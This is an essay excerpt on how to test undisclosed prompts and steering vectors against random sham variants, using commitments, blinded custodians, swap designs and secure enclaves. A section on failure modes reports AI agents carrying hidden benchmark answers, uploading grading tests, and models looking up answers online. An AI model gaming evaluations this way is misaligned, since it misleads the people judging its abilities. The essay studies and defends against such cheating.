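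- **The difference for each pair, dᵢ.** The finished vector is only their average, and nobody can work backwards from it to the individual differences. Without them the buyer can't build sign-flipped shams or calculate A. The buyer doesn't need the texts themselves for this, but does need them to check for giveaways such as a "No" at the start of every correcting answer.
- **A record of the search.** It should list every layer, strength and set of pairs that the seller tried, so that the random vectors can have the same number of attempts.
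- **A precise claim.** The anti-sycophancy vector would pass if its maker claimed only that it beats a random push of the same dose. It would fail if the claim were that no other direction does nearly as well.

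## Testing a technique whose formulation is secret

Sellers of secret techniques will rarely hand over everything on that list, since the secret is what they are selling. But a tester can't draw random variants of a formulation without knowing what kind of thing it is. Callahan's secrecy didn't prevent this, because Pignotti knew his method and Callahan had to tell every client which points to tap. The buyer of a secret prompt or steering vector may never see it, in which case what a test can show depends on how much the seller reveals.

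### Three levels of access

| What the seller reveals | Possible shams | Claim the test can check |
|---|---|---|
| The full text or vector, to one trusted tester | Any, including paraphrases, reorderings and sign-flipped vectors | The exact formulation matters |
| Only the rules of composition | Formulations drawn at random under those rules | The seller chooses better than chance |
| Only a service that returns outputs | None, unless the service tailors its formulation to each case | The service helps, or beats the buyer's own prompts |

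Showing the text to a trusted tester allows the strictest comparison, but outsiders can't judge whether the shams were fair, because the tester can't publish the paraphrases. A good paraphrase would give away the prompt. A second tester, chosen by the buyer and bound by the same confidentiality agreement, could check the shams.

As an example of the second level, suppose the seller says that the prompt consists of six instructions from a published list of 40, in an order chosen by a secret method. The tester can draw at random from about 2.8 billion such prompts without learning which one the seller uses. If the claimed prompt does no better than these, the secret method has added little or nothing. The test can't show whether the wording of the 40 instructions matters, because the claimed prompt and the shams share it. Somebody also has to check that the claimed prompt obeys the stated rules.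 If it contains a seventh instruction that isn't on the list, the comparison is unfair because the shams lack that instruction.

For a steering vector, the rules may need to specify only the model, the layer, the tokens to steer and the vector's length. To match the dose, the seller or a trusted third party would also have to run the secret vector on neutral prompts.

A buyer who can test only the finished service can compare it with the bare model and with their own prompts, which may be enough to decide whether to pay for it. But if the service does better, the reason could be the secret wording, a better model, extra computation or a search engine. A cooperative seller can narrow this down by letting the tester replace the secret prompt while the rest of the service stays the same. The tester still needs the rules for composing the prompt to write a suitable replacement.

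### A protocol for a secret prompt

The following steps suit a seller who will show the prompt to one custodian trusted by both sides.

1. The seller and the tester write down the claim, the model, the type of question, the variant pool and the smallest advantage that would count as success.
2. The seller publishes a sealed commitment to the prompt and gives the prompt to the custodian.
3. Someone independent of the seller draws the random variants, using a random number that nobody could have known before the seal, such as the next lottery result.
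4. The custodian gives every prompt a code number and leaves sealed copies of the key with two other people.
5. A program runs all the coded prompts in random order on one fixed version of the model, using questions the seller has never seen.
6. Scorers who don't know which prompt produced which output grade the outputs, and the tester publishes a score for each code number.
7. The custodian opens the key and confirms that the claimed prompt matches the commitment.

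To make the commitment, the seller uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The seller publishes

commitment = SHA-256(salt followed by prompt),

where the salt is a long random string that stays secret until the unsealing. Anyone who later receives the salt and the prompt can repeat the calculation and see whether the result matches.

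The salt matters because people can guess short or formulaic prompts. Without it, a rival could find the matching prompt by hashing all 2.8 billion combinations of the 40 instructions, which should take a modern graphics card less than a minute. A random salt of 32 bytes makes this infeasible because the rival would have to guess the salt as well. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes the same weakness in commitments to small pieces of a model, where an auditor who suspects certain values could confirm the guess. Both sides should also agree on the salt's length, or the seller could later pass off the first few words of the prompt as part of the salt.

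A matching commitment shows that the text hasn't changed since the seller sealed it, but not that anyone used that text in the test, so the custodian has to load it. A seller could also seal 20 prompts and later open only the one that did best, so the written claim should name a single commitment.

Keeping the model constant during a test is difficult when it runs on another company's computers. Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer without supplying the date in the prompt, so OpenAI was apparently adding hidden text. If the tester runs the claimed prompt on Monday and the variants on Tuesday, a change overnight could look like an effect specific to the claimed prompt. Running the prompts in random order spreads such changes evenly over the claimed prompt and its variants. Using a private copy of an open-weight model avoids the problem.

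Labeling answers with code numbers doesn't hide their style. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) treated its comparison of answers with citations as secondary for this reason, and kept the systems' identities from both the scorers and the analysts.

Researchers already use most of these steps for prompts that aren't secret. In *PROMPT*, Hu, Sandhu and Wasif (2026) fixed their prompts, images, random seeds and decision rules in advance, published hashes of the files and scored the answers blind. In one experiment, a prompt had to beat its control by 15 points on a test of which way up a mammogram was. It beat the control by 14.1 points, so they reported that the hypothesis had failed.

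### Giving each case a formulation made for another

Some sellers claim to tailor the formulation to each case, for instance by writing a new prompt for every user or task. A tester can check this claim without knowing how the tailoring is done. The seller produces a formulation for each of, say, 100 cases. The tester scores every case with its own formulation, then shuffles the formulations so that each case gets one made for another, and scores the cases again. If the tailoring works, cases should score better with their own formulations than with the shuffled ones.

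This swapped-assignment design matches the dose almost perfectly because both conditions use the same 100 formulations. The formulations can stay encrypted, as long as the service will apply one case's formulation to another case. A tester could have done the same with Voice Technology by having pairs of clients tap each other's sequences.

Medical researchers use the design in neurofeedback, where people watch a display of their own brain activity and try to change it. In *A protocol for MIndfulness-based Neurofeedback to augment DBT psychotherapy*, the control group watches recordings of other participants' feedback, so both groups see the same amount of apparent success, which could itself be motivating. *Activity or connectivity?*, a study of people with Huntington's disease, also checked that the borrowed signals had very little correlation with the recipients' own. With a high correlation,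 the control group might have received roughly accurate feedback by accident.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) ran a similar test on political messages. GPT-4 wrote some messages to suit the reader's age, politics and other attributes, some to suit attributes the reader didn't have, and some for nobody in particular. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved readers' opinions, compared with a control group.

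| Message | Average of four issues | Support for NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored to the reader | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Tailored to the wrong attributes | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Not tailored | 6.2 | 8.4 |

Averaged over the four issues, correct tailoring had no significant advantage over wrong tailoring (p = 0.15). On NATO, correct tailoring clearly beat wrong tailoring (p < 0.001), but the untailored message was more persuasive than either. Someone who ran only the swap on that issue would have correctly concluded that the choice of attributes mattered, but might then have paid for tailoring that made the messages less persuasive. The swap therefore needs to be run alongside an untailored message, to show whether tailoring helps at all.

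A swap can also exaggerate the value of tailoring. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) gave a model a compressed history of each user's earlier articles to help it sort news stories into categories, then replaced that history with other people's.

| History | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4 |
| A random user's | 69.2 |
| A similar user's | 75.8 |
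| Assembled from other users' articles to match the user's own in category and content | 78.4 |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1 |

Replacing a user's history with a random user's lowered the score by 10 points, but that drop overstates how much the model had learned about each user. A random user also writes about different subjects, and most of the loss disappeared when the borrowed history covered similar ones. The random history was also worse than no history, so part of the drop is harm from misleading information. In a separate experiment with users the model had not seen in training, a user's own history beat a similar user's by only 0.65 points (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 2.2).

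A service that tailors prompts to tasks by a secret method can be tested by swapping its prompts between tasks. If the tester swaps a prompt for tax questions with one for poetry, the tailored prompts will probably do better, but this could be simply because they mention the right topic, which anyone could do without the seller's method. Swapping prompts between two tax questions is a harder test of whether the method adds anything. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses a graded series of swaps like this for user profiles, and also checks whether the matching procedure could produce an apparent advantage by itself.

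Even a good swap tests only the tailoring. If all 100 formulations contain the same excellent general advice, every case will do well with any of them, and the swap will show no difference. Even if the tailored formulations win, the seller's way of tailoring may be no better than an ordinary one.

### How a secret test can go wrong

A secret technique may contain the answers to the public benchmark used to test it. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, from the maintainers of that benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent whose program file contained encrypted solutions to the benchmark's tasks. Another agent uploaded the tests used to mark each task, which the company that entered it called an accident. A long secret prompt has room for such answers, and random variants of it would not contain them.

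The main defences are using new questions and blocking the model's internet access. According to NIST, the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and their performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked a site that hosts many benchmarks. If the test runs through the seller's service, the seller sees every question, so a retest needs new ones.

A service may also run a different model from the one it names. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the usual case, in which a provider secretly substitutes a smaller model to save money. A seller whose technique is being tested has the opposite incentive. During the test, the seller could use a stronger model, or ask the same model five times and return the most common answer, and testers would wrongly attribute the improvement to the secret prompt.

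Catching this from the outputs is hard. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that if a provider substitutes another model for only some requests, no single response reveals it. Its method searches a batch of responses for ones that would be unusual for the named model. Even a perfect version of this method might not detect that the right model had made five attempts. It is simpler for the tester to run the model, or to send the shams through the same service. But a seller who can tell which requests contain shams could handle those requests badly.

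A seller who supplies the sham as a "placebo mode" can also rig the test by making it confusing enough for anything to beat it. This can happen by accident too. Hu and colleagues asked a model which way each letter E on an eye chart was pointing. Their full prompt scored 98.6%, a minimal prompt scored 74.8%, and a control without the key rule for working out the direction scored 50.1%. The control's remaining instructions lowered its score, so the full prompt's advantage was 48.5 points over the control but only about 24 over the minimal prompt. Including a minimal prompt in every test makes such a sham easy to spot.

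Changes after the seal are harder to rule out with a service, because the seller can edit the prompt during the test without changing the published commitment. A seller may also change something without realizing it breaks the rules. Terminal-Bench's maintainers found that one company had altered the time limits in its submission, and the company said it hadn't known this was cheating. The written agreement should therefore list everything that has to stay fixed, including time limits, tools and the number of attempts, and specify what happens if something breaks during the test.

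### The BioElectric Shield

Even if nobody cheats during the test, the seller can dispute afterwards which condition was which. This happened with the BioElectric Shield, a crystal-filled pendant that cost between £119 and £749. Its American makers said it increased muscular strength, reduced stress and protected the wearer from mobile phones and other people's negative energies.

For *A Test of the Bio-Electric Shield*, Blackmore and Rose obtained twelve identical-looking pendants from the company after long negotiations. Six contained the proper crystals and six were placebos, and only the company knew which. Twelve university staff and postgraduates each wore one for several weeks while the researchers regularly measured their grip strength and mood. The wearers became calmer (p = 0.04), but those with real pendants did no better than those with placebos on any measure.

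With six people in each group, this experiment could have detected only a very large difference. The paper published in 2002 included two more experiments. According to the research database EMF-Portal, each measured the grip strength of 40 people while they held a mobile phone to the ear, and they again did no better with a real pendant than with a sham.

Blackmore's *Testing the Bioelectric Shield* includes the correspondence that followed. On 26 May 1999, the company's president, Virginia Brown, and its British distributor had brought the coding key to the laboratory and watched the researchers decode the results. The results were negative, so they discussed whether the coding could be wrong. The next day Brown left a message saying she was 99.9% sure it was right, and on 8 June she wrote that all the pendants had been correctly coded.

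In February 2003, after the paper came out, the journal's editor forwarded a letter in which the pendant's inventor, Charles Brown, said that the company had opened the returned pendants and found that some real ones had been numbered as shams. He also said the company had told Blackmore but no longer had emails from that time. Blackmore had no record of such a message, and Virginia Brown later suggested that it had never arrived. The editors considered the claim unfounded and did not print the letters.

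The written confirmation and the long delay count heavily against the company, though an honest mistake is still possible. Swapping the labels of one real pendant and one placebo would have reduced the expected difference between the groups of six to two-thirds of its true size. Two such swaps would have reduced it to one-third, and three to zero.

Charles Brown wrote that he investigated because the results differed so much from those of eleven other studies. If the real pendants had won, he would presumably have had no reason to open them. When a maker checks the labels only after an unwelcome result, the check can overturn only failures.

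Blackmore and Rose guarded against manipulation of the data, but they depended on the company for the pendants, the placebos and the key, and then sent the pendants back. An independent person could have opened a few pendants at random before the test, kept a copy of the key, and stored the pendants afterwards so that both sides would be present at any later inspection.

This is much easier with prompts, because the custodian can keep exact copies. The coding key can list each file's hash beside its code number, and anyone with access to the files can check the hashes years later. Before the main run, the seller should also try the installed prompt on a few practice questions and confirm in writing that it works as intended, so that the seller can't later claim the tester loaded the wrong version.

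### Testing without showing anyone the secret

If the two sides can't agree on a custodian, a secure enclave can do part of the custodian's job. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. It also produces a signed hash of the software it is running, so both sides can check which program will handle their data before they send any.

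In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues used an enclave to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety questions. Google kept the model's weights secret, and the evaluators kept their questions secret from Google.

The same arrangement would suit a secret prompt. The seller would load the prompt, and the tester would load the questions and a program for drawing shams. The software in the enclave would check the prompt against its commitment, run every condition and release only the scores, because models sometimes repeat their instructions and the full outputs could leak the secret. A language model inside the enclave could paraphrase the prompt, which would allow the closest kind of sham without any person reading the secret, but then nobody could check the quality of the paraphrases.

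Users of an enclave have to trust the chip maker and the cloud company not to conspire against them. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the enclave's signature. Some of the code for running Gemini was also proprietary, and the evaluators knowingly accepted that they couldn't inspect all of it. The pilot is good evidence that such a test is practical, but weaker evidence that it would stop someone determined to cheat.

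The technology has improved quickly. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes an earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which used only the old, public model GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that publishes a signed record linking a score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. It ran without graphics chips and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for ordinary use of a graphics chip. Trask and colleagues used an enclave with a graphics chip, reported less than 5% extra computation, and found that legal agreements and code review were now the main obstacle.

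Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the hardware. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) describes a system in which a provider publishes a commitment to its model, hidden prompt and settings, then attaches a proof to each response. Anyone can use the proof to check that the response came from the committed prompt, without seeing the prompt. This would expose a seller who edited the prompt after sealing it.

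The protection is incomplete, because the proof checks only a sample of the computation. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Proofs are also slow to produce. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds to produce on a GPU, though checking it took about a hundredth of a second. A test of 100 prompts on 400 questions would need 40,000 proofs, or about 208 days on one GPU. Proving only a random sample of the responses would take less time.

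Neither method improves a badly designed test. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes enclaves for funding agencies that want to score applications with a secret rubric. It stresses that enclaves can confirm which rubric the model used but not whether the model's judgement was good. Similarly, an enclave can confirm that the sealed prompt and the agreed shams ran on the agreed questions, even if the shams were weak and the questions too easy.

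A short search of preprints and the web found no published trial of an undisclosed prompt against random variants of itself. Cost is probably not the main reason. Hu and colleagues estimate that a minimal run of their protocol takes about 150 model calls and costs about $15. At that price per call, testing 100 prompts on 400 questions would cost about $4,000. Pignotti complained in 2005 that trade secrecy made it impossible to verify Voice Technology independently, and suggested that the American social workers' code of ethics might forbid members to use proprietary secrets. The seller of a secret prompt can now offer it for independent testing without publishing it.
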